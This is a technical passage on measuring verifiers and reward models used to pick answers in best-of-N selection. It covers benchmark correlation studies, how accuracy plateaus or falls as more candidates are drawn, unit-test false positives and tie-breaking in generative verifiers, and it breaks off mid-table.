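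*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations. A language model inserted one specific fault into a record of an agent's work or into its final report, and the judge scored the original and the faulty version separately. In a second test, the original had to outscore four to seven faulty versions at once. The judges were less accurate in this test, and their accuracy fell more on the long records of an agent's work than on the final reports.

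Accuracy was bound to fall somewhat in the second test because the original wins only if it wins every pair, so the same scores can't give a higher accuracy than they give on the hardest pair. The result shows that accuracy on pairs overstates how often judges would select the sound version from a larger set, but it doesn't show that having more candidates confuses them. The candidates were also edited copies of one original, which may be harder to tell apart than independent samples.

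Their pairwise accuracies are also easy to misread. The best judges reached only 45.7% on reasoning faults and 54.5% on tool-use faults, and Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning. The test counts a tie as a failure, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a judge was worse than a coin toss. A judge that always gives both versions the same mark scores 0% here but has an AUC of 0.5. Pairwise accuracies from two benchmarks may not be comparable if the benchmarks treat ties differently.

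The selection rule matters even for a perfect ranker. In another example from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, four of five candidates share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct candidate scores 2. Best-of-5 submits the correct answer because it has the highest individual score, but weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and submits the wrong one, 4 points to 2.

### What the correlation studies found

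A direct way to test a benchmark is to score many verifiers on it, measure how useful each one is in practice, and check whether the two correlate. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of this kind. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes problems that each have 32 answers from a single generator, and it keeps only those with both correct and incorrect answers.

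Frick and colleagues wanted to predict how well a reward model works for training, not for best-of-N. They used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices. They put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. The ratings come from 12,190 votes, which also covered three models without this training for comparison. The middle column gives each reward model's average accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same problem.

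| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

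The correlation between the two columns is 0.60. Without the first row it is 0.33, so one reward model accounts for much of the apparent relation. Agreement with human votes was a better predictor than accuracy on correct and wrong answers, as expected when human votes are also the target. The study's headline correlation is 0.77, but with only nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measure and subject, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high.

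One study found that reward models with higher scores on RewardBench tended to produce chatbots that people liked less. RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark of reward models, consists of pairs of one better and one worse response. The finding helped to discredit high RewardBench scores as evidence of usefulness, but it is weak evidence about best-of-N, because a reward model can be good for training a chatbot that people like without being good at recognising correct mathematics.

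The choice of reward models also worked against RewardBench. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked recent models with high RewardBench scores, and correlations shrink when the things compared are alike. If the relation is linear with the same scatter everywhere, and a group's benchmark scores vary only u times as much as those of all verifiers, a correlation of r becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

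With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, this gives a correlation of 0.46. A benchmark can therefore reliably separate good verifiers from bad ones but be much less reliable for choosing among the top ten. With only nine models, a weak positive correlation can easily come out negative by chance.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four responses per prompt. In most subjects only one is correct, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the first RewardBench. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first benchmark. Malik and colleagues evaluated over 100 reward models and report that the new scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results.

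It is reasonable to expect better agreement than in 2024. Picking one response from four is closer to best-of-N than judging a pair is, and best-of-N performance is closer to what the benchmark measures than a model's popularity after training. The group of reward models is also larger and probably more varied, which raises the correlation without making it easier to choose between two strong ones. The benchmark is still an imperfect match for a system that samples from a single generator, because its responses come from 20 models, some of which were instructed to make mistakes, so a reward model may be able to identify wrong responses by their style.

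A high average score can also hide a weakness in the subject a verifier is needed for. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average on RewardBench 2, 84.1%, but scores 77.6% on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5% but scores 89.8% on mathematics. These models are no longer current, and Malik and colleagues reported the better of two prompting methods for Gemini, which favors it slightly. But the 12-point difference on 183 mathematics questions is too large to be chance, and a team choosing a mathematics verifier by average score would have picked the weaker of these two at mathematics.

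Malik and colleagues found that training performance can drop significantly when the reward model comes from a different family than the model it trains. The reward model that scores highest on the benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for training even if it is a good one for best-of-N. A claim that a benchmark "correlates with downstream performance" is hard to use without knowing whether "downstream" means training or best-of-N.

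### The cost of choosing on the wrong panel

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* directly measures how much accuracy a team loses by trusting the benchmark, which a correlation doesn't show. The verifiers had to pick the true statement from a pair about a video, and the study used two kinds of false statement. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears. One false statement was that the phone never appears, and the other was that the jars are fully visible when the phone first appears. A verifier can reject the first by noticing the phone, but has to check the jars to reject the second.

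The researchers compared eight configurations, with each of four models giving verdicts both directly and after written reasoning. They chose the best configuration on 320 of the 400 videos and tested it on the other 80, repeating this over many splits. The test always used the second kind of false statement.

| Kind of false statement used to choose | Accuracy on the test videos |
|---|---|
| Denies that the event happened | 54.13% |
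| Changes a detail | 63.01% |

Using the wrong panel lost 8.88 points (95% confidence interval 2.46 to 15.30) and always led to choosing InternVL with direct verdicts. In a separate check, that configuration rejected 86.5% of the denials with the video and 74.6% without it, so most of its success came from the implausibility of the denials rather than from the video.

The direct verifier chosen on denials also did worse than the one chosen on changed details at selecting among real answers. Another model wrote five answers to each question. Its first answer was right 44% of the time, and at least one of the five was right about 72% of the time. The verifier chosen on denials raised accuracy from 44% to about 48%, which closed roughly 15% of the gap between 44% and 72%. The one chosen on changed details raised it to about 53%, which closed roughly 33% of the gap.

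Changed details were the more realistic test here, because 73 of the 100 wrong answers that the researchers checked by hand got a detail wrong, while three denied the event. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. When the choice was limited to the four configurations with written reasoning, the loss was 4.5 points and the interval included zero. The models were also mid-sized video models, so the 8.88-point loss may not carry over to mathematics problems. It is still easy to make the same kind of mistake there, for example by choosing a verifier based on its score on inserted errors or on another generator's solutions.

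### How to check a benchmark before relying on it

The easiest check is to recompute the benchmark's AUC within problems. Each problem needs at least one correct and one wrong candidate, preferably from the same generator. The verdict test specified earlier has two of each, which gives four pairs per problem and 1,200 pairs per generator. The evaluator should say how the average weights the problems. For the logit gap, the within-problem AUC was 0.583 when every pair counted equally and 0.615 when every problem counted equally. Weighting problems equally is the natural choice for a system that submits one answer per problem.

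An average can again hide a few unusual problems. In a follow-up analysis, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems and found a strong signal in only three. In two of those, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. A histogram of the AUC for each problem would show when only a few problems have a strong signal, and an AUC for length alone would help explain why.

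It also helps to report the pooled AUC of a baseline that scores each candidate only by its problem's solve rate. The solve rate estimate has to come from a separate set of candidates, because an estimate from the other candidates in the same set gives wrong candidates higher scores than correct ones. In Tim's problem, three of eight candidates are correct, so each correct candidate has two correct ones among the other seven, and each wrong candidate has three. Every correct candidate therefore scores 2/7 and every wrong one 3/7, which makes the within-problem AUC 0 instead of 0.5.

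If the within-problem results look good, the team next compares the benchmark with actual selection by running several verifiers on both the benchmark and a selection test with the team's own generator. Suppose five verifiers give these results.

| Verifier | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 58% |
| C | 80% | 66% |
| D | 88% | 74% |
| E | 90% | 70% |

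Although the correlation is 0.98, choosing the verifier with the highest benchmark score gives E, which is four points worse than D. The team should report this loss alongside the correlation. Iyengar proves that if predictions are too high by different amounts, choosing the option with the highest prediction loses at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors. The loss is therefore small when the errors are similar and zero when they are equal. Here the benchmark overstates best-of-N accuracy by 10 to 20 points, so the loss can't exceed 10 points.

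The team should measure the loss on problems that played no part in the choice, as the video study did. It should also include the strongest verifiers it is considering. Adding weak ones would raise the correlation but wouldn't help the team choose. Even with 30 verifiers, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.57 to 0.89, and few teams will test that many verifiers. With three or four serious contenders, it is simpler to use the benchmark to discard the clearly bad verifiers and run the selection test on the rest.

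## Testing what happens as more candidates are drawn

A selection test at N = 8 is weak evidence of how the same verifier will perform at N = 200. Coverage can only rise as the generator draws more candidates, but the accuracy of the submitted answers may rise with it, level off far below it, or fall. Accuracy levels off when the verifier accepts a steady share of wrong candidates, and it falls when the highest scores go to wrong candidates. Either can happen with a verifier that scores well on a balanced test.

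### Why success levels off

If a verifier only accepts or rejects candidates, the system can draw N candidates and submit one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Each candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = T·p, and is accepted, correct or not, with probability s = T·p + F·(1 − p).

The system succeeds if the verifier accepts at least one candidate and the one submitted is correct. The chance that the verifier rejects all N is (1 − s)^N, so the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − s)^N. The chance that an accepted candidate is correct is a/s, the precision on that problem, however many candidates the generator draws. Multiplying the two gives

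success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula, and a longer one for several generators, assuming that the candidates for a problem are independent. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s. The table shows a problem with a solve rate of 5% and three verifiers that each accept 90% of correct candidates.

| N | Coverage | Success, F = 10% | Success, F = 1% | Success, F = 0 |
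|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 25.0% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 79% | 31.8% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 32.1% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The verifier with F = 10% has a balanced accuracy of 90%. With 100 candidates, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the system submits a wrong answer two-thirds of the time. Increasing N from 30 to 100 improves this almost not at all, because with 30 candidates the verifier already accepts at least one nearly every time.

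The three verifiers are about one point apart at N = 3 and up to 67 points apart at N = 100. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower success by at most N × F on average, so a test with few candidates hardly measures the false positive rate.

In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the same ceiling differently, by treating selection as moving probability from the generator's answers to the correct ones. They also find a regime in which performance stops changing. For a system that submits the first accepted candidate, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is (1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)·(T − F)). For the verifier with F = 10%, this is 0.68, which matches a ceiling of 0.32.

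The plateau also means the system can stop drawing candidates for a problem once the verifier accepts one, because under this rule further draws can't raise the chance of success. In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success rate.

### Unit tests and weaker generators

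Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for unit tests in the HumanEval experiment described earlier, generating at least 200 programs per task from each of several models. In one task, the program must return only the positive numbers from a list. One wrong solution converted decimal numbers to whole ones and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

When a weaker model's program passed the original tests, it was more likely to be wrong. If only 80% of a model's passing programs are correct, its accuracy can't exceed 80% even with unlimited draws, so it can't match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that several of the models they tested couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would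 raise the limit considerably.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite trend. On the same benchmark, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between model ability and this acceptance rate was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different rate, the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

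Both trends can hold at once. As an example, we can combine Iyengar's two rates with made-up solve rates of 20% and 90%, assuming the tests accept every correct program.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 20% | 90% |
| Share of wrong programs that the tests accept | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong and accepted, of all programs | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Accepted, of all programs | 21.2% | 93.1% |
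| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 5.7% | 3.3% |

The strong generator's mistakes are much harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct. A report that gives a "false positive rate" for different generators therefore has to define the term.

For verifiers that return scores, Iyengar found that much of this effect comes from the threshold. The wrong answers came from two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

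A shift of this kind affects any system that uses a fixed threshold or mixes candidates from two generators. It doesn't affect best-of-N with a single generator, because the candidates stay in the same order. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust. The comparison covers only two generators from one family, so a team that changes its generator should measure the error rates again rather than assume that a new threshold is enough.

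### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

When a system picks at random among accepted candidates, its success rate never falls as N grows, but its value can, because a program with a hidden bug may do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, no submission a value of 0, and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty. They then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average value, ignoring the computation required.

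The best number of candidates to draw was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With larger penalties it could be zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model.

This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the problems have a solve rate of 80% and half have 5%, and the verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. Almost all the easy problems get an accepted answer within three draws, and 97% of those answers are correct. Later draws mostly add accepted answers to the hard problems, and only 32% of those answers are correct.

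| N | Average value if a wrong answer costs nothing | If it costs 1 | If it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.33 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.29 | −0.76 |

Drawing more answers to a problem helps only if the precision on that problem exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With c = 4, the threshold is 80%. The best number of attempts therefore depends on the application, and Stroebl and colleagues give no evidence about which penalties are realistic. The best number also varied between models. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when the penalty was low, because their share of wrong answers rose more slowly with the number of attempts.

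Human graders found a similar pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem. They grouped the problems by whether it took two, three to four, or five to eight attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. In the second and third groups, every attempt before the accepted one had failed. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing the group. They found 28% of the solutions faulty in the first group, 35% in the second and 49% in the third.

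Each figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. It supports the general point that an accepted solution deserves less trust when many attempts on the same problem have failed. However, it doesn't show how often a verifier without a reference answer would submit a wrong answer. The program that accepted these solutions compared their final answers with a reference, and the mathematicians also counted flawed reasoning behind a correct answer as a fault.

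### Why accuracy can fall

With many candidates, only the top of the score range matters for best-of-N. Suppose a verifier gives each answer one of three scores, and the problem has a 50% solve rate.

| Score | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates | Correct share at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| high | 90% | 8% | 92% |
| low | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If a high or top score counts as acceptance, the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. But the 2% of wrong candidates that get the top score outrank every correct one.

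Half of all draws get a low score, 49% a high score and 1% the top score. The highest score among N candidates is "low" only if all N are low, which has probability 0.5^N. It is "low" or "high" if none is at the top, which has probability 0.99^N. The difference, 0.99^N − 0.5^N, is the chance that the highest score is "high". Multiplying each chance by the correct share at that score gives

best-of-N accuracy = 0.5^N × 0.10 + (0.99^N − 0.5^N) × 0.918.

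This is a special case of a formula Iyengar gives for scores in any number of bands, with ties broken at random. The table compares the faulty verifier with a repaired one that gives the same 2% of wrong candidates a high score instead of the top score.

| N | Chance that a top-scored wrong candidate is present | Faulty verifier | Repaired verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
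| 6 | 6% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| 16 | 15% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| 32 | 28% | 66.6% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 33.6% | 90.0% |

The faulty verifier's accuracy peaks at N = 6, and from N = 61 on it is lower than the accuracy of submitting a single sample without a verifier. Drawing more candidates helps at first because a correct one with a high score is more likely to be present. Later, it mainly gives the generator more chances to produce the rare wrong answer that the verifier scores highest, such as the $42 solution to Tim's cable bill.

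With the same verifier, accuracy doesn't decline as more candidates are drawn if the system picks at random among the accepted candidates instead of using their scores. It levels off at a/s = 0.45/0.5, or 90%, because the few top-scored candidates are no more likely to be picked than the other accepted ones.

### How few test items reveal the fault

A test with 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates would contain about two of the faulty verifier's top-scored mistakes. Both verifiers give the other 198 candidates the same scores. Their true and false positive rates are identical, and the AUC is 0.89 for the faulty verifier and 0.90 for the other. If the evaluation recorded only verdicts, no number of test items would distinguish the two verifiers, because a high score and a top score both count as acceptance.

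If a verifier gives its top score to 2% of wrong candidates, a test on recorded scores can detect the fault only when the sample includes at least one of them. A sample of 50 wrong candidates has a 36% chance of including none, and a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. The test needs about 150 wrong candidates for a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures assume that candidates are independent, but such mistakes often cluster on a few problems.

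The number of candidates needed per problem depends on the N the system will use. A wrong answer that appears on average once in N draws is present in about 63% of sets of N candidates, so it can do great harm if it gets the highest score. A pool of 3N candidates lacks it only 5% of the time. For best-of-100, that means drawing about 300 candidates per problem.

### A decline on GSM8K

One of the oldest declines, and the best known, comes from Cobbe and colleagues, who varied the number of solutions per GSM8K problem for a verifier with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to appear as more solutions are drawn. Their usual 100 solutions gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

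The turning point of 400 comes from one small verifier from 2021 and shouldn't be treated as a general limit. A different training set or generator could raise or lower it.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that letting the highest-scored solutions vote on the final answer was a partial remedy. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. In the three-score example, 100 candidates contain on average one mistake with the top score, plus 45 correct and four wrong candidates with a high score. Best-of-100 selects a top-scored mistake whenever there is one, but that mistake would usually lose a vote among the top ten.

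### The slope at the start of the ROC curve

Dorner and colleagues found the exact condition that separates these cases. The ROC curve starts at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts nothing. Its slope there is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate as the threshold approaches the highest possible score. If T′(0) is this slope and p is the solve rate, then as N grows without limit,

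best-of-N accuracy → T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p).

This is the precision formula with the ratio T/F taken at the top of the score range. The faulty verifier's curve starts with a slope of 0 because the strictest threshold accepts wrong candidates and no correct ones, so its limit is 0. The repaired verifier's curve starts with a slope of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives a limit of 90% at a solve rate of 50% and 32% at a solve rate of 5%. If some correct candidates score higher than any wrong candidate can, the limit is 100%.

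For a finite N, the formula is

best-of-N accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and ψ(F) is the share of all candidates that score below the threshold with false positive rate F. A wrong candidate at that threshold is selected if the other N − 1 all score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Adding this up over all possible positions of the wrong candidate, and over the N candidates, gives the chance that a wrong one is submitted. When N is large, ψ(F)^(N−1) is close to zero except near the origin, where ψ is close to 1, so only the start of the curve has much effect on this chance.

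Dorner and colleagues also prove that best-of-N accuracy on a problem can fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere as the threshold is lowered. Some band of scores then contains a smaller share of correct candidates than a band below it. A team can check for this by sorting each problem's candidates into score bands and seeing whether the share of correct candidates rises with each higher band. Pooling all problems before sorting can hide such a drop, since a high score may also mark an easy problem.

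### Why results at small N don't predict large N

At N = 2, best-of-N accuracy on a problem is p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC, where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct, so two verifiers with the same AUC on that problem have the same accuracy. At N = 1,000, accuracy depends on a small part of the ROC curve that has almost no effect on the AUC.

Dorner and colleagues prove that measuring best-of-N accuracy up to some fixed N cannot determine its limit as N grows. Suppose a verifier's accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, and someone has measured it for every N up to 50. Another verifier can match those measurements arbitrarily closely but approach 100% as N grows, and a third can match them just as closely but approach zero. Assuming the curve is concave rules out a later decline, but accuracy could still stay where it is or climb to 100%.

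The proof shows that such verifiers can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Dorner and colleagues also tested real verifiers in the paper, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers on GSM8K and MATH-500. Each verifier reasoned about a solution and gave it a mark from 0 to 10, and in most tests the score was the average of five marks.

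For a few individual questions, the team sampled and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and compared the formula's predictions with simulated selection. The two agreed closely. The team reports the size of the errors for one question, where they were below one percentage point. The curve and the simulation used the same 1,000 answers, so this confirms the formula but doesn't test forecasting from new data. On one GSM8K question, the verifiers had almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

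The experiments on the full test sets used Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On GSM8K, both verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, but the larger one was noticeably more accurate with more samples. A comparison only at small N would have missed this difference. On both benchmarks, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples. The difference disappeared as the number grew, as the theory predicts, because both methods have the same limit. These are small models on fairly easy benchmarks, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

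Iyengar's forecasts show how well extrapolation can work in practice. His SPLIT method estimates solve rates and the verifier's error rates from a small labeled pilot, then enters them into the success formula. The main alternative fits a power law to the pilot's results and extends it to larger sample counts. The table gives the average forecast error over all the larger counts.

| Setting | Largest N | SPLIT | Power law |
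|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Public tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Highest verifier score, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |

SPLIT has a large advantage with the simulated verifier, whose behavior matches the formula's assumptions, but only a small one with real tests. When the system submits the highest-scoring candidate, SPLIT does worse than the power law, even though it forecasts only as far as N = 16. Iyengar attributes the difficulty to the highest scores. Replacing the observed extreme scores with those of a normal distribution changed a five-point overestimate into a seven-point underestimate.

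A forecast with an average error of two or three points is accurate enough to help a team decide which configurations to test, especially for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. The team can't use it to certify a best-of-N system at an untested N, because the pilot may contain no example of the rare mistake that the verifier will select at that N.

### Where accuracy keeps rising

Success doesn't have to level off at a low rate or decline as more candidates are drawn. If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, as with a formal proof checker, success follows coverage, reduced only by the correct candidates it rejects. Unit tests can come close to this. On CodeContests, the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but had high false positive rates for a minority. With budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 units, where one unit covers one sample from a model with 8 billion parameters,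 SPLIT's plans succeeded on 2.9%, 7.1%, 11.0% and 15.3% of problems, and the success rate was still rising at the largest budget in this comparison.

Scores can also remain useful as more candidates are drawn. Weaver, a method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines many imperfect verifiers into one score. When Iyengar used it to choose among solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500 problems, accuracy ranged from 86% to 93% for N between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% for selection by the verdicts of language models. On GPQA's science questions, the same score reached only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single verdict per candidate. A score whose selections improve with N on one benchmark may therefore select poorly on another.

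How the system uses the verifier should also change with N. For bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. SPLIT chose no threshold at N = 1, a lenient one at N = 2 and a stricter one from N = 4. A strict threshold lowers a, which limits success when there are few candidates, but it usually raises a/s, which limits success when there are many. Submitting the highest-scored fix matched the best threshold at N = 1 and beat every tested threshold from N = 2 to N = 16.

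### How to run the test

The test uses the final system's generator, prompt, scoring method and tie-breaking rule. Changing how the verifier produces its score, such as by averaging several verdicts, can change the top of the score range, so it requires a new test.

**The test should go up to the N that the system will use.** The selection test described earlier has 64 candidates per problem, which by the 3N rule is enough to look for rare mistakes at N = 20 or so. For best-of-256, the rule requires 768 candidates per problem, or 230,400 for 300 problems. If that is too many, the team can generate 768 candidates for each of 60 randomly chosen problems, or 46,080 in total, and use the other 240 problems to measure accuracy at smaller N. Average accuracy on 60 problems will have a wide margin of error, but the team can still see what kinds of candidates the verifier selects when there are many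 to choose from.

For each problem, a person reads the highest-scored candidate that the answer checker marked wrong, and first checks whether that label is right. If the checker marks a correct answer wrong, a good verifier will pick that answer more often as N grows, and its measured accuracy will fall. Once the labels are right, the person sorts the remaining mistakes by cause, such as a misread question, a missing case, or formatting that the verifier rewards. A cause that appears on many problems may be fixable in the prompt or the training data, but any such fix needs to be tested on a fresh test set.

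Plotting the curve separately by solve rate shows any decline on the hard problems, which an average over all problems can hide. Suppose the repaired verifier from the example above is used on 80% of the problems, which have a solve rate of 80%, and the faulty one is used on the other 20%, which have a solve rate of 10%.

| N | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.0% | 27.1% | 83.0% |
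| 16 | 97.3% | 39.3% | 85.7% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 17.4% | 81.3% |

With 300 problems, an evaluator could easily mistake the change in the last column for noise. But accuracy on the hard problems falls by more than half between N = 16 and N = 64, and those are the problems for which a team would draw more candidates. The plot should include coverage for each group, which shows whether the generator or the verifier has stopped accuracy from rising.

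**A report should state the largest N tested.** Others can check a claim such as "Accuracy rose from 71% at N = 8 to 78% at N = 64, the largest N tested." "Accuracy improves with more candidates" also covers values of N that the team has never tried. If the team later needs a larger N, it has to extend the pool and repeat the inspection.

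## Measuring verifiers that reason and vote before they score

A generative verifier samples its reasoning just as a generator samples solutions, so it may accept a candidate on one run and reject it on the next. Each verdict can take thousands of tokens (the fragments of text a model writes), and the system can sample several verdicts on the same candidate. An evaluation therefore has to cover both the model that writes the verdicts and the rule that turns them into a score.

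### GenRM and what followed

The best-known early verifier of this kind is GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. They trained a language model to write a step-by-step check, called a rationale, before its "Yes" or "No". For the mathematics problems, they generated the training rationales with Gemini 1.0 Pro, giving it a correct solution to make errors easier to find. They kept only rationales whose verdict matched the label.

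When a 9-billion-parameter GenRM chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, using 32 rationales per solution, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Much of such a gain can come from using any trained verifier. On abstract algebra questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, accuracy was 37.9% with a single sample, 50% with best-of-N using a discriminative verifier, and 53.5% with best-of-N using GenRM. A version of GenRM that answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so the rest of the gain came mainly from the written reasoning.

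Later verifiers such as Heimdall reason at much greater length, and some need no special training. In 2024, the trained GenRM models beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, although they were built on weaker models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead prompts ordinary models. On a test of which of two videos shows a robot making more progress, its method was right 87.4% of the time. The best reward model trained on robot data was right 81.4% of the time.

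### Four ways to get a score

1. **The probability of "Yes" after one rationale.** This requires a model that reveals its token probabilities.
2. **The average of that probability over K rationales.** Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes.
3. **The share of K verdicts that accept.** This works with any model.
4. **A rating, such as a mark from 1 to 20.** The system can use the mark the model writes, or average all possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

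The second and third rules can rank candidates differently. In this made-up example, A has more accepting verdicts, but B has the higher average.

| Candidate | Probability of "Yes" after each of five rationales | Average | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 3/5 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.62 | 2/5 |

The difference is usually smaller in practice, because once the verifier has found an error in its rationale, its verdict is nearly certain. GenRM's published scores fit this pattern. The wrong solution about the equation of a line scored 0.438, the average that 14 certain acceptances and 18 certain rejections would give. If the score arose that way, a single verdict on this solution would be wrong 44% of the time.

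If the verifier accepts a candidate with probability q, the share of its K verdicts that accept the candidate has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/K). For q = 0.44, that is 0.50 with one verdict, 0.18 with eight and 0.09 with 32. More verdicts reduce the effect of chance on which candidate wins, but they do not change q.

### Ties and the rule that breaks them

K verdicts allow only K + 1 different scores. With one verdict per candidate, all accepted candidates tie for first, and the tie-breaking rule determines which one the system submits. The table shows the chance of a correct answer on Tim's cable bill as the original scores become coarser.

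| Score | Tied for first | Random choice | Most frequent answer among the tied | Success if any tied candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| rounded to marks out of 5 | 1, 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| verdict at 0.5 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Coarse scores help here only because the highest-scoring answer is wrong. Choosing the most frequent answer combines the verifier with voting, so the system must also beat plain voting. The last rule needs the labels, so only a faulty evaluation program would apply it.

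*LLM-as-a-Verifier* measured ties on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. Its written marks tied in 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 5.5% when averaged over 16. Its probability-weighted marks never tied, and they were higher for the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. One weighted evaluation was about as accurate as the average of 16 written marks.

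The way ties are treated can make this advantage look larger than it is. In the paper's example, the verifier scored the same pair 100 times. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Mark | Correct attempt higher | Tied | Correct attempt lower | Accuracy if ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
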